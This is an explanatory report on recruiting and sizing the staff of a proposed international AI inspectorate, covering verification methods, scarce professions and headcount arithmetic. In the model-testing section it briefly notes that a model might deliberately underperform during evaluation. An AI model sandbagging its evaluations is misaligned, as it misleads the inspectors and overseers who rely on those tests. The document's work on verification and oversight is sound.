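# Recruiting and retaining technical experts for an international AI inspectorate

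## What an AI inspectorate would do and who would employ its inspectors

An international AI inspectorate would be a standing body whose staff check, on site and remotely, whether states and companies comply with an agreement on advanced artificial intelligence. Arms control specialists call this "verification". As of December 2026, no such inspectorate or agreement exists. A handful of designs have been proposed, and two international bodies do comparable work for nuclear material and chemical weapons.

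Governments disagree about whether to create an international AI inspectorate. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission asked UN member states to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The US openly opposes the idea. A White House official said the US would press the other G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). At a Security Council meeting on 23 September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The US and China did reach a narrow deal on AI incidents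 around the same time (Center on International Cooperation, 2026, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*).

Britain has proposed something lighter than an inspectorate, the Manchester Compact, which includes independent safety checks. At the end of November the prime minister was still asking other governments to support it, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). That month the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking for a multilateral framework with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

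### What an agreement might limit

An agreement could set rules for training runs, in which a developer uses many chips for weeks or months to build a model from large amounts of data. It could limit the chips or the data centres that house them. It could also set conditions on deployment, such as requiring a powerful model to pass certain tests before release.

Most proposals start from compute, meaning specialised chips and the processing done on them, because chips are physical and expensive and few companies make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks international rules could focus on the world's five to ten biggest companies, and that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three firms. The usual measure of a training run is its total floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps the chips perform.

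*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into two jobs. The first is to check a party's declarations, including whether the stated code and data produced the model and whether the model has the properties the rules require. The second is to detect undeclared activity by accounting for all use of known data centres and looking for hidden ones. The paper covers only activity that uses thousands of chips over several months, which excludes most smaller-scale work.

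Inspectors would count chips against a register, read training code and test models. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, adds the task of making sure that nobody carries a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the building on a thumb drive. These checks would not establish that the rules are good. An inspector can confirm that a training run stayed under a set number of operations without knowing whether the resulting model is safe, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge.

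### The designs on paper

The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation whose researchers think that AI far beyond human ability could well cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty for a coalition led by the US and China. Its main limits are these:

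- No training run may exceed 10^24 FLOP, which is a little less than some well-known models of 2025 took.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must sit in a declared facility.

Sixteen H100s at full speed perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a cluster just under the limit could therefore pass the lower threshold unnoticed but would struggle to reach the upper one.

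Under the draft agreement, states would hand over a register of their clusters within 120 days, update it every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A Coalition Technical Body, whose divisions would include chip tracking, chip use and research controls, would review code and data and keep a list of permitted training methods. But a monitored run would need written approval from inspectors representing the US and China who are physically present at the site. The draft therefore calls for two workforces, an international technical staff and a corps of national inspectors. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

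"An IAEA for AI", named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, is a looser label. In Belfield's version, an International AI Agency would grow out of the existing network of national AI institutes, the government bodies that test and study advanced AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute. It would start with model evaluations and progress over years to trial audits and inspections of data centres. Under a companion agreement, only states with certified domestic regulation could import the most advanced chips, which would give states a reason to join.

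Brundage, who works on AI verification and supports the idea of an inspectorate, says it would mainly need access and credibility. Its credibility would depend largely on hiring people who know the subject, come from many countries and have a reputation for sticking to the facts. He also acknowledges that this may achieve little. Hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, and the country was bombed anyway. He expects the ten largest data centres to be fairly easy to monitor and the top hundred or thousand much harder. It may be harder still to tell whether a company has quietly disabled a safety feature that was slowing its research.

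Two reports from July 2025 examine whether verification is technically feasible. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) deliberately made pessimistic assumptions and still concluded that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. They are much less hopeful about AI in mobile devices such as weapons. One of their schemes for data centres would install special-purpose verification hardware and add a shared, mutually verified data centre that runs checks without exposing any party's secrets.

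The RAND paper sets out six largely independent layers of verification:

1. security features built into the chips;
2. devices that tap the data passing between chips;
3. sensors that record, for example, power use;
4. whistleblower programmes;
5. interviews with staff;
6. national intelligence work.

Baker and colleagues think parties could probably circumvent the first three layers until engineers solve several open problems. The personnel-based layers could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a party determined to cheat. An inspectorate founded in the next year or two would therefore probably depend heavily on its people and have to add the hardware-based layers as they became available.

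Some of these designs share authors. Brundage co-wrote both the RAND and Oxford reports, and Scher co-wrote the Oxford one. Agreement among the designs is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they came from separate groups.

### Existing inspectorates and the three kinds of employer

The two closest working models are the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. The OPCW, based in The Hague, has around a hundred inspectors and enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Both bodies' inspectors are international civil servants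 who answer to the organisation, not to a government.

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the US and the Soviet Union each employed their own inspectors and sent them to monitor the other side. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

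An inspector can thus work for another party to the treaty, as at Votkinsk, or for a body that the treaty creates, as at the OPCW. The third possibility is a body that already exists. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, relies on the IAEA in this way. (Who pays the salary is a separate matter, since a government can lend a person to an international body and keep paying them, an arrangement known as secondment.)

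The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, at Uppsala University in Sweden, has data on how often states chose each arrangement. Its database covers 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and sorts them into four levels of oversight, with "verified compliance" at the top (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026). For agreements at that level, it lists each verification mechanism separately and records who inspects, how much access they get and what the inspection is for, such as checking an initial declaration or following up a suspicion. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, uses these 99 mechanisms to compare bilateral (two-party) agreements with multilateral ones (more than two parties). The multilateral counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

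| Who inspects | Bilateral agreements (61 mechanisms) | Multilateral agreements (38 mechanisms) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The parties' own inspectors | 58 (95%) | 20 (53%) |
| A body the treaty creates | 3 (5%), together with the row below | 10 (26%) |
| An existing body | counted in the row above | 8 (21%) |

The gap between the two columns is wide enough to take seriously, but the split within the multilateral column is much less certain. If the 38 mechanisms were independent draws, a 95% confidence interval around the 53% would run from about 37% to 68%. They are not independent, because one treaty can contribute several mechanisms that the same negotiators wrote. The sample is even smaller for challenge inspections, which a party demands when it suspects cheating. International bodies conduct 9 of the 13 in the data, compared with 21% of all mechanisms. This suggests that international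 bodies play a larger role in challenge inspections, but the figure would change if two or three treaties had been drafted differently.

The analysis has other limitations. It came out of a two-day online research sprint in April 2026, which the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data* page describes. An article introducing the database was still under review, according to the Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. Chennery and colleagues count 31 agreements containing the 99 mechanisms, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33 for the same 99. More fundamentally, the data cover only cases where states had already accepted inspection, and they record what treaties provided for, not whether inspectors caught violators.

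Two teams drew different recommendations from the same numbers. Chennery and colleagues would begin with bilateral oversight of labs by governments while laying the groundwork for an international inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a purpose-built organisation modelled on the OPCW, and they see "strong historical precedent" for international inspectors in a multilateral treaty. A figure of 47% seems too low to call the precedent strong. Their practical argument is better, because hundreds of mutual inspections would be harder to coordinate than inspections between two states, and a state will find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

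They also found that international bodies use remote monitoring, such as the IAEA's permanent cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors do. This matters for AI because most designs include continuous monitoring of chips. If an agreement starts between the US and China, the record suggests that national inspectors would do the checking. The case for a permanent international staff grows stronger as more states join and more of the checking is done remotely.

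### Why staffing is harder than in nuclear or chemical inspection

Whoever employs the inspectors will compete for them with the companies they inspect. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that arms control has recruited from fields with limited private-sector alternatives. In AI, by contrast, frontier labs (companies that develop the most capable models) would like to hire anyone who can analyze a training run well enough to catch a violation, often at several times an inspector's salary.

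AI inspectors' knowledge also dates quickly. The chemical weapons protocols of 1997 still largely hold because chemical weapons have not changed much, whereas Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the cycle of change in AI at 6 to 24 months. Sarin has no civilian use, so finding it is strong evidence of a weapons programme, but the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an AI inspector has to judge whether a capability is dangerous.

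Scher and colleagues estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall about threefold each year. This is one reason their draft restricts research as well as chips, and lets the head of the technical body change thresholds immediately for up to thirty days in urgent cases. If the research restrictions failed and the trend continued, then a little over four years after the signing, a run of 10^22 FLOP would produce what took 10^24 FLOP at the start. Inspectors who hadn't updated their knowledge since the signing would then be looking for training runs a hundred times too large.

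## The specialists each inspection task requires

Only some of an inspectorate's work requires the people whom frontier labs most want to hire. Customs analysts can check sales records and data-centre technicians can count chips, and many industries employ both. Inspectors need scarcer skills to establish what the chips computed or what a finished model can do. Researchers have described verification methods in much more detail than the people who would use them, so one has to infer the professions from the methods.

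### Sales records and chip counts

An analyst first compares a party's declaration with the records companies create when they make, sell and ship chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes this check for US export controls. The analyst picks a random sample of chips and follows it through the export licence, purchase order, invoice and buyer's statement of intended use. The analyst then checks the carrier's tracking data, the bill of lading (the shipping document that lists a cargo and the parties to it) and the warehouse's receiving log. Names, quantities and destinations should match at every step.

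The analyst has to know trade documents and how companies distribute chips. Chips are hardest to trace where a few large distributors sell to a scattered network of small resellers. Export-compliance staff, customs officers and forensic accountants already have most of these skills. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest that analysts also look for surges in chip imports that a region's declared data centres can't explain. Companies can forge documents, and Avellar and Grunewald think checking them works only against violators of low to moderate sophistication. They also think language models could do much of the reading, so this team could probably stay small.

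The declaration needs a standard form. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) models one on the itemised list of nuclear material that a facility sends to the IAEA. The AI version would cover chips, host processors, memory, storage, networking hardware and cooling systems. Headquarters therefore needs someone who can tell whether the listed networking equipment suits the work the operator says the chips do.

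A data-centre technician could learn to do the on-site work, including the checks for deception. The inspector takes the list of serial numbers and a map of the racks and checks a random sample, which is mostly warehouse work. But inspectors can be deceived, as a 2026 US criminal case suggests. Prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme used non-working replicas of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check the credentials of everyone they meet against a list sent in advance, probe machines to confirm that they run, and examine stickers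 for tampering.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that basic serial numbers don't hold up against a determined adversary, and suggest giving each chip an identifier that is hard to copy, such as a secret cryptographic key. A chip designer working with its government could also understate how fast a chip runs. To check for this, Baker and colleagues propose taking a few chips apart layer by layer and scanning them under an electron microscope. That requires semiconductor engineers and a laboratory, but the chip industry already does this work for fault investigations and intellectual-property disputes, so the inspectorate could hire a contractor.

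### Power, cameras and network monitors

Inspecting a data centre's building and power supply needs electrical and mechanical engineers who have built or run data centres. The IAEA compares nuclear facilities with their building plans, sometimes during construction, to check for hidden rooms or pipes. In a data centre, the engineers would look for hidden rooms full of chips, hidden power cables and unmetered generators. They would then calculate how much electricity the declared chips should draw and compare this with the meter readings. Scher and Thiergart put the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. The comparison is fairly simple in a hall full of identical machines, but difficult where old and new chips, or AI and non-AI chips, share the building.

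*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now but labour-intensive, and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Cameras and seals can cover the time between visits. A technician points the cameras at the chips so that analysts can see whether anyone adds, removes or rewires them. The technician later returns to check the cameras and seals for tampering. Nuclear inspectorates have employed such technicians for decades.

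Network monitoring requires more specialised people. One of Scher and Thiergart's preferred near-term methods is to divide a data centre into pods of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. The slow connections can carry the text that a finished model writes, but not the much larger updates that thousands of chips exchange when they train a model together. A network engineer could confirm this arrangement without seeing any code, by inspecting the cables and switches and using cameras to show that nobody changes them. But new ways of spreading training over slow connections could get around the limit, so the inspectorate would also need a machine-learning engineer to keep revising it.

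Devices that record the traffic itself are harder still. Baker and colleagues calculate that a tap on a connection carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so the device has to sample or analyse the data as it passes. The host will also suspect the device of spying. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties agree on one simple design and let the host take apart a random sample of the devices. An inspector who fits them therefore needs to know their firmware (the low-level software built into hardware) well enough to answer questions from the host's engineers.

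Better hardware could eventually reduce the need for inspectors, but a founding director shouldn't count on it. Expert views in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* on developing such hardware range from feasible in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

### Confirming what the chips computed

Suppose a company declares that a cluster spent March training a particular model. It hands over the code, the data and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. An inspector picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, resumes training from the earlier one with the declared code and data, and checks whether the result matches the later one. This takes a small fraction of the computing used for the whole run.

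Baker and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, say the inspector has to establish two things:

- **Faithfulness:** running the declared workload really does produce the declared results.
- **Uniqueness:** nobody could in practice have produced this declaration except by running that workload.

Much of this work requires machine-learning expertise. Two honest runs of the same code can differ slightly because chips round numbers in different ways, so a specialist has to judge whether a mismatch is noise or a sign of cheating. A company could also join the records of two different runs. A random sample would probably miss the join, so the inspector needs tests that cover the whole record but take little computing. For example, a model should perform better on the data it was most recently trained on than on data it wasn't trained on, and its performance should improve at roughly the usual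 rate as more computing goes into training. Inspectors need experience training models to recognize the usual rate.

But a record can pass such tests and still be a fake written afterwards, or a true record of work on other chips. Cryptographers can tie the record to a time and a machine. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. If the company gives inspectors a hash of each checkpoint when it saves it, it can't secretly substitute another one later, and the hash doesn't reveal the model. A digital signature made with a key inside a chip can show which hardware produced a result. Cryptographers can also ensure that the company couldn't have chosen the model's random starting point to suit a forgery.

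Cryptography alone isn't enough either, because a valid signature shows only that a certain chip signed a certain record. A company might label code "training" when it just copies in finished weights prepared elsewhere. The signature would still be valid, but a machine-learning engineer who read the code could notice that no learning took place.

Machine-learning engineers and security engineers also have to cooperate on confidentiality. In Confidential Computing, both parties to an inspection approve a program, and a chip runs it on data that neither shows the other and releases only the result. The machine-learning engineer decides what the program should test, and the security engineer decides whether the chip keeps the data secret.

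That second judgement is difficult. Baker and colleagues describe the record of hardware security features as mixed at best, and note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module. One academic they interviewed put the number of hardware-security researchers in the US at 100 to 200, including graduate students, with perhaps a handful of groups that are very good at breaking hardware. Another estimated that Europe has at least 200 serious researchers. Both figures are guesses from 2024, but the pool would be tiny even if the true numbers were twice as high. A state that wanted to cheat at the hardware level would probably need people from the same pool.

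The inspectorate also has to add up the declared workloads and show that they account for nearly all the chips' time. Chips can run at from below 1% to around 90% of their theoretical speed, according to Baker and colleagues. A company could therefore claim that a workload runs slowly, run it faster, and use the time saved for undeclared work. Engineers who tune large training runs know how fast a workload should run, and they mostly work at AI companies.

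Scher and Thiergart describe a way to rely less on inspectors who can review code. An inspector with temporary access to the code confirms that the chips are doing approved work while instruments record the chips' power use and network traffic. Afterwards, technicians monitor only the instruments and call the inspector back when the readings drift or the company changes its software. It is unclear how stable the readings would be, and a company that updates its software every week would need many return visits.

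Much of the scarce labour would go into building tools before anyone visits a site. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of partial re-running as "medium", meaning that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the technical problems in a year. They have low confidence in most of these ratings and call the assumptions behind them very optimistic. For this development work, Baker and colleagues rank computer-security research experience above broader expertise in software, machine learning and computing hardware. They also discuss having AI agents do some of the checking, after which the parties could wipe the agents' memory. They wrote in 2025 that it was unclear when agents would be capable and reliable enough. Agents have improved a great deal since then, and it may now be harder to find one that rival governments both trust.

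### Testing models and interviewing staff

A model tester has to confirm that the model on the test machine is the one the company uses, and then find out what it can do. A fixed list of questions isn't enough. Scher and Thiergart note that evaluators may need to try different prompts, train the model further and let it run code, and that a model might deliberately underperform or its developer might make it do so. This work mainly requires machine-learning engineers who specialise in evaluation, but they need help from experts in the field being tested, such as a biologist who can tell whether an answer would help someone make a pathogen.

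Governments already struggle to find these specialists. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes regulators' staff shortage as particularly acute for expertise in AI agents. An inspectorate would also have to test candidates itself, because there is no recognised qualification. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) finds that no criteria or institutions exist for accrediting AI evaluators, even though participants in a survey it reports rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification.

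Interviews need fewer AI specialists, but still need some. The interviewer asks employees what they worked on and looks for answers that conflict with each other or with the declaration. Police investigators, auditors and former weapons inspectors know how to do that. Lawyers agree the scope of the questions with the host beforehand, so that interviews aren't used to collect trade secrets. They also work out protection for whistleblowers. Interpreters have to know the technical vocabulary, because a mistranslated term can make an honest account look inconsistent.

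A company might also send the wrong people to be interviewed. Baker and colleagues suggest checking interviewees' publications and whether they know what someone in their job should know. Only a person who has done similar work can judge that knowledge, so a machine-learning engineer has to take part in the interviews.

Interviewing everyone who worked on a model would take a lot of time. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3 and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues would make every interviewee's visit the same length, so that an employer can't identify whistleblowers by how long they stayed. If an interviewer, an engineer and an interpreter spent half an hour with each of 287 people, the interviews would take about 430 hours of staff time, or 54 working days for one person, so an inspectorate would probably interview a sample.

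### Searching for undeclared sites

Satellite images can show a data centre or its power lines under construction, and infrared images can show the heat it gives off. But these images are unlikely to show whether the building holds AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, and a state could build underground or release the heat into a large body of water. Imagery analysts therefore need to work with electricity grid specialists and the supply-chain analysts who check sales records. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, partly because fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced chips.

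Krawec's account of the IAEA shows how open-source analysts might fit this into a working day. The agency's software collects news, scientific papers, social media posts and other material, labels each item and ranks it by likely relevance. It refreshes the collection twice a day. Each analyst has a portfolio of countries and spends between five minutes and an hour a day confirming items, discarding them or correcting their labels. In a roughly annual review, the agency then compares the material with the state's declarations and inspectors' findings. An AI inspectorate would most need arms-control analysts for this kind of review, since they are used to weighing incomplete evidence about a government that may be lying.

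These analysts could come from related fields. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that already works on remote sensing and verification, as a possible base for an American verification team. Espionage would stay with national agencies. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of violations from those agencies, and that states would take on new risks by authorising an international body to spy. The inspectorate would need a few analysts who can judge whether a government's tip is sound.

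### Which skills are scarce

The scarcity ratings in this table are rough judgements. Only the hardware security ratings are supported by figures, which are the two interviewees' estimates.

| Task | Profession | Scarcity | Teach it or buy it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check declarations and sales records | Supply-chain analysts, forensic accountants | Low | Customs staff can learn it; contractors can do much of it |
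| Count and identify chips | Data-centre technicians; chip engineers for suspect hardware | Low for technicians, high for chip engineers | Technicians can learn it; laboratories can examine chips under contract |
| Check plans, power and cooling | Electrical and data-centre engineers | Moderate | Power-plant engineers can learn it; engineering firms can supply it |
| Install and guard cameras, seals and network monitors | Surveillance technicians; network and firmware engineers | Low for cameras, moderate to high for monitors | Nuclear technicians can learn the cameras; contractors can build monitors if all parties vet them |
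| Confirm a declared workload | Machine-learning engineers; cryptographers and hardware-security experts | Very high | Hard to teach; contractors can build tools, but staff should judge the results |
| Test models | Machine-learning evaluators; specialists in biology, cyber security and other fields | Very high for evaluators | Other machine-learning engineers can learn it; many contractors may also work for the labs |
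| Interview staff | Investigators, lawyers, interpreters, plus a machine-learning engineer | Low except for the engineer | Investigators can learn the basics of AI; agencies can supply interpreters |
| Search for undeclared sites | Imagery, open-source and arms-control analysts | Low to moderate | Nuclear analysts can learn it; companies sell satellite images |

Contractors would need supervision. Avellar and Grunewald think independent auditors could do document checks and site inspections for the US government if it accredited them, but no accreditation system exists yet. An international body would also have to persuade each party that the auditor wasn't working for another party.

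The six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose need these professions at different times. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need investigators, lawyers and interpreters from the first day. National intelligence needs analysts to receive it. Power sensors and network taps need engineers to design, install and maintain them, and machine-learning engineers to interpret the data. Security features inside chips need cryptographers and hardware-security experts, mostly years before inspectors can rely on those features. The inspectorate should recruit some of the scarcest specialists first, because if it hired only for the layers that already work, it would never get the others.

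### A five-person team on a three-day visit

Imagine a site that declares 100,000 H100s, in 12,500 servers of eight chips each, under an agreement that limits the size of training runs. The inspectorate might send:

- a team leader with experience in arms control, who handles access and disputes with the host;
- a data-centre power engineer;
- a hardware-security engineer;
- a machine-learning engineer;
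- an interpreter with technical training.

The lawyers, cryptographers and supply-chain analysts stay at headquarters. They have already agreed on the interview rules, collected the hashes of the company's checkpoints and reconciled the sales records.

On the first day, the leader checks the credentials of the company's representatives. The power engineer walks through the building with the plans and follows the cables, while the hardware-security engineer examines seals, cameras and meters. The machine-learning engineer goes through the declared workloads and picks stretches of training at random to re-run overnight on a small cluster that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart think such a cluster could take one to six years to develop, so early teams would have to rely more on reading code.

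The team spends the second day counting servers and interviewing employees. The two hardware specialists split 300 randomly chosen servers between them. At three minutes per server, the checks take each specialist seven and a half hours. Meanwhile, the other three could interview about 14 employees for half an hour each. On the third day, the machine-learning engineer raises any mismatches with the company's engineers, the power engineer compares the meter logs with the declared workloads, and the leader records what is still unresolved.

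If 1% of the servers were dummies (125 machines standing in for 1,000 missing chips), a sample of 300 would include at least one about 95% of the time. If only three were dummies, the chance would be about 7%. Those three would stand in for 24 missing chips, which is more than the 16 that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows outside declared facilities. To enforce a limit that low, inspectors would have to count every machine or rely on cameras at the exits.

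The power meters wouldn't reveal a thousand hidden chips. The chips would draw about 1.3 megawatts, while Scher and Thiergart cite a report that training one of Meta's models made a data centre's power use swing by tens of megawatts. The engineer is more likely to find the chips by following a cable.

The team has no spare capacity, so if the machine-learning engineer falls ill, nobody can check the workloads and the interviews become much less useful. Where everyone speaks the same language, the interpreter's place could usefully go to a second machine-learning engineer.

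### Counting chips or judging models

The right mix of staff depends on what the agreement limits. If it limits only the number and location of chips, another technician could replace the machine-learning engineer, and most of the headquarters staff could be supply-chain and imagery analysts. An inspectorate could recruit nearly all of these staff from customs services, data-centre operators and nuclear safeguards. It would still need a few hardware-security experts to deal with forged chip identities.

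A limit on the size of training runs requires machine-learning engineers and cryptographers to confirm workloads. The draft by Scher and colleagues also restricts research, and would enforce this partly through interviews and whistleblowers. To recognise forbidden research from an employee's description, its inspectors would need the skills to do that research themselves.

If the agreement sets conditions on what models can do, the five places might go to a leader, two evaluators, a specialist in the dangerous field and a hardware-security engineer who confirms that the company has supplied the right model. Three days would probably be too short, because evaluators have to design new tests in response to what they find. The team could do without the power engineer on most visits.

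Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify an agreement to share AI chips, within political limits, but could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation. A new inspectorate might begin by inspecting chips, which requires staff who are fairly easy to find. But as algorithms improved, it would soon have to either lower its chip limits and count more small sites, or start judging the models themselves and compete with the labs for evaluators.

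## How many people the inspectorate would need

An inspectorate that covered 86 large AI data-centre sites would probably need 300 to 370 inspectors and 650 to 1,300 staff in total. These numbers depend most on which sites are covered and whether inspectors stay at some of them day and night, both of which treaty negotiators would decide. A simpler case with 60 sites shows how the estimate works.

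### Visiting inspectors

The number of visiting inspectors is:

*sites × visits per year × people per visit × days per visit ÷ field days per inspector*

Field days are the days an inspector can spend on inspection travel each year. An IAEA vacancy notice for inspectors starting in early 2024 lists "around 100 days of duty travel per calendar year". Inspectors spend the rest of their working time preparing visits, writing up results, reviewing data from cameras and seals, and comparing states' declarations with satellite images and trade records. An inspectorate that sent its inspectors out for 200 days a year would have to hire others to do this other work.

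If the inspectorate sent a team of five to each of 60 sites four times a year, and each visit took three days on site plus a day's travel each way, it would need 60 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 6,000 person-days a year. At 100 field days per inspector, that is 60 inspectors. Each site takes 100 person-days a year, which equals one inspector's field days, so on these assumptions the inspectorate needs as many visiting inspectors as there are sites.

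Four visits a year is a reasonable guess. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has states update their chip registers every 90 days, so inspectors could check each update.

### Round-the-clock posts

Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people. A year has 8,760 hours. An IAEA inspector gets six weeks' holiday, which leaves 1,840 working hours a year at 40 hours a week, and public holidays, illness and training reduce that to roughly 1,700. Dividing 8,760 by 1,700 gives 5.2.

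Two such posts at 20 of the 60 sites would therefore add about 200 people, more than three times the visiting staff. Scher and colleagues think chip owners could probably get around today's remote monitoring, so until it improves, the chips would have to stay off unless inspectors stayed on site. Two posts would also suit their rule that US and Chinese inspectors must both approve a monitored training run on site, since each country could fill one.

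The same draft cites the precedent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. This arrangement at 20 data centres would take 40 people instead of 200, but each pair could cover at most 39% of the hours in a year.

Whether 40 would be enough depends on the violation. A large training run lasts for weeks, so an inspector who works only day shifts has many chances to notice it. Someone could carry chips out in one night, but cameras and seals should record that. Round-the-clock posts are therefore most useful where the parties don't trust the cameras and seals, which may well be the case in the first years.

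### Support staff

According to an IAEA bulletin, the agency's safeguards department has about 870 staff, including a core group of about 275 inspectors who regularly go into the field. The department has about 2.2 other staff for each of these inspectors, including analysts, laboratory scientists and equipment technicians.

The ratio leaves out some administrative staff because the department belongs to a larger agency. According to CNN, the whole IAEA has about 2,500 employees, many of whom work on nuclear power, safety and other programmes. A separate AI inspectorate would need its own lawyers, accountants and recruiters. Adding a guess of 0.3 such people per inspector raises the ratio to 2.5, so the 60 visiting inspectors would need 150 colleagues.

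Resident inspectors probably need less support, since they do some of the monitoring that cameras and analysts would otherwise do. If every two residents needed one support worker, the 200 residents would add 100 support staff, and the inspectorate would have 510 people. If residents needed as much support as visiting inspectors, it would have 910.

The nuclear ratio may not carry over well to an AI inspectorate. IAEA inspectors collected 600 environmental samples and 565 samples of nuclear material in 2023, according to an IAEA fact sheet, and laboratories had to analyse them. An AI inspectorate would have no equivalent of this routine work, but it would have to build many of its own tools, and Scher and Thiergart's feasibility rating allows for up to 200 experts working for a year on partial re-running alone. The ratio could easily be higher than 2.5 at first and lower later.

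### How the formula compares with real inspectorates

The IAEA's own numbers suggest that 100 field days is too optimistic. In 2023 its staff carried out 3,136 verifications in the field and spent 14,302 days there. At 100 days each, 143 inspectors could have done that. With 275 inspectors, the average was 52 days. (heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives a higher headcount in its title, which would lower the average to 41, but the IAEA's own figure is the better one to use.)

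Travel time may explain part of the gap, because it counts as duty travel but perhaps not as days in the field. Some inspectors are also in training or managing others. If the 52 days exclude travel, each visit in the example should count as three days, and 60 sites need 69 inspectors. If they include travel, 60 sites need 115, so a budget for 60 inspectors would be too small in either case.

IAEA visits, however, take much less work than the ones in the example. Each verification took an average of 4.6 person-days, while the example has five people on site for three days, or 15 person-days. The agency has had decades to standardise its work, and its count of more than 1,300 facilities in 2024 includes minor locations outside the main nuclear plants. If AI visits ever took as little work, 60 sites would need only about 21 inspectors. That seems unlikely while inspectors still have to read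 unfamiliar code and argue about what it does.

The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, which is within the range of 69 to 115. This only weakly supports the estimate, because chemical plants and data centres need different amounts of attention.

The missile factory at Votkinsk is the best guide to how many inspectors a permanent presence would need. If all thirty Americans there worked shifts, they filled about six posts around the clock. Their job was also narrower than an AI inspector's would be. According to Scher and colleagues, the treaty let them weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving the site, but not go inside it. Thirty people at each of 20 data centres would come to 600. Better cameras would allow a smaller team today, but two posts per site is already only a third of the Votkinsk staffing.

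### The number of sites

The most useful count of sites is *AI data centers*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. In September 2026 it covered 86 sites, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. With 86 sites instead of 60, and still two posts at each of the 20 largest, the formula gives 86 visiting and 200 resident inspectors, 286 in total.

At the IAEA's actual rate of field days, the 86 sites would need 99 to 165 visiting inspectors, depending on how the IAEA counts travel. Residents would bring the number of inspectors to between 299 and 365, and support staff would bring the total to between 650 and 1,280. Without any permanent posts, the total would be 350 to 580. If one in every team of five were a machine-learning engineer, the visiting staff would include only 20 to 33 such engineers.

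The count of 86 isn't a list of every site that matters. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers find data centres through company announcements, news, databases, social media and earlier work, and then study satellite images and permits. They could miss a site that its owner never announced. Their coverage has also changed a lot. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described an earlier version with 13 large US data centres, which held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.)

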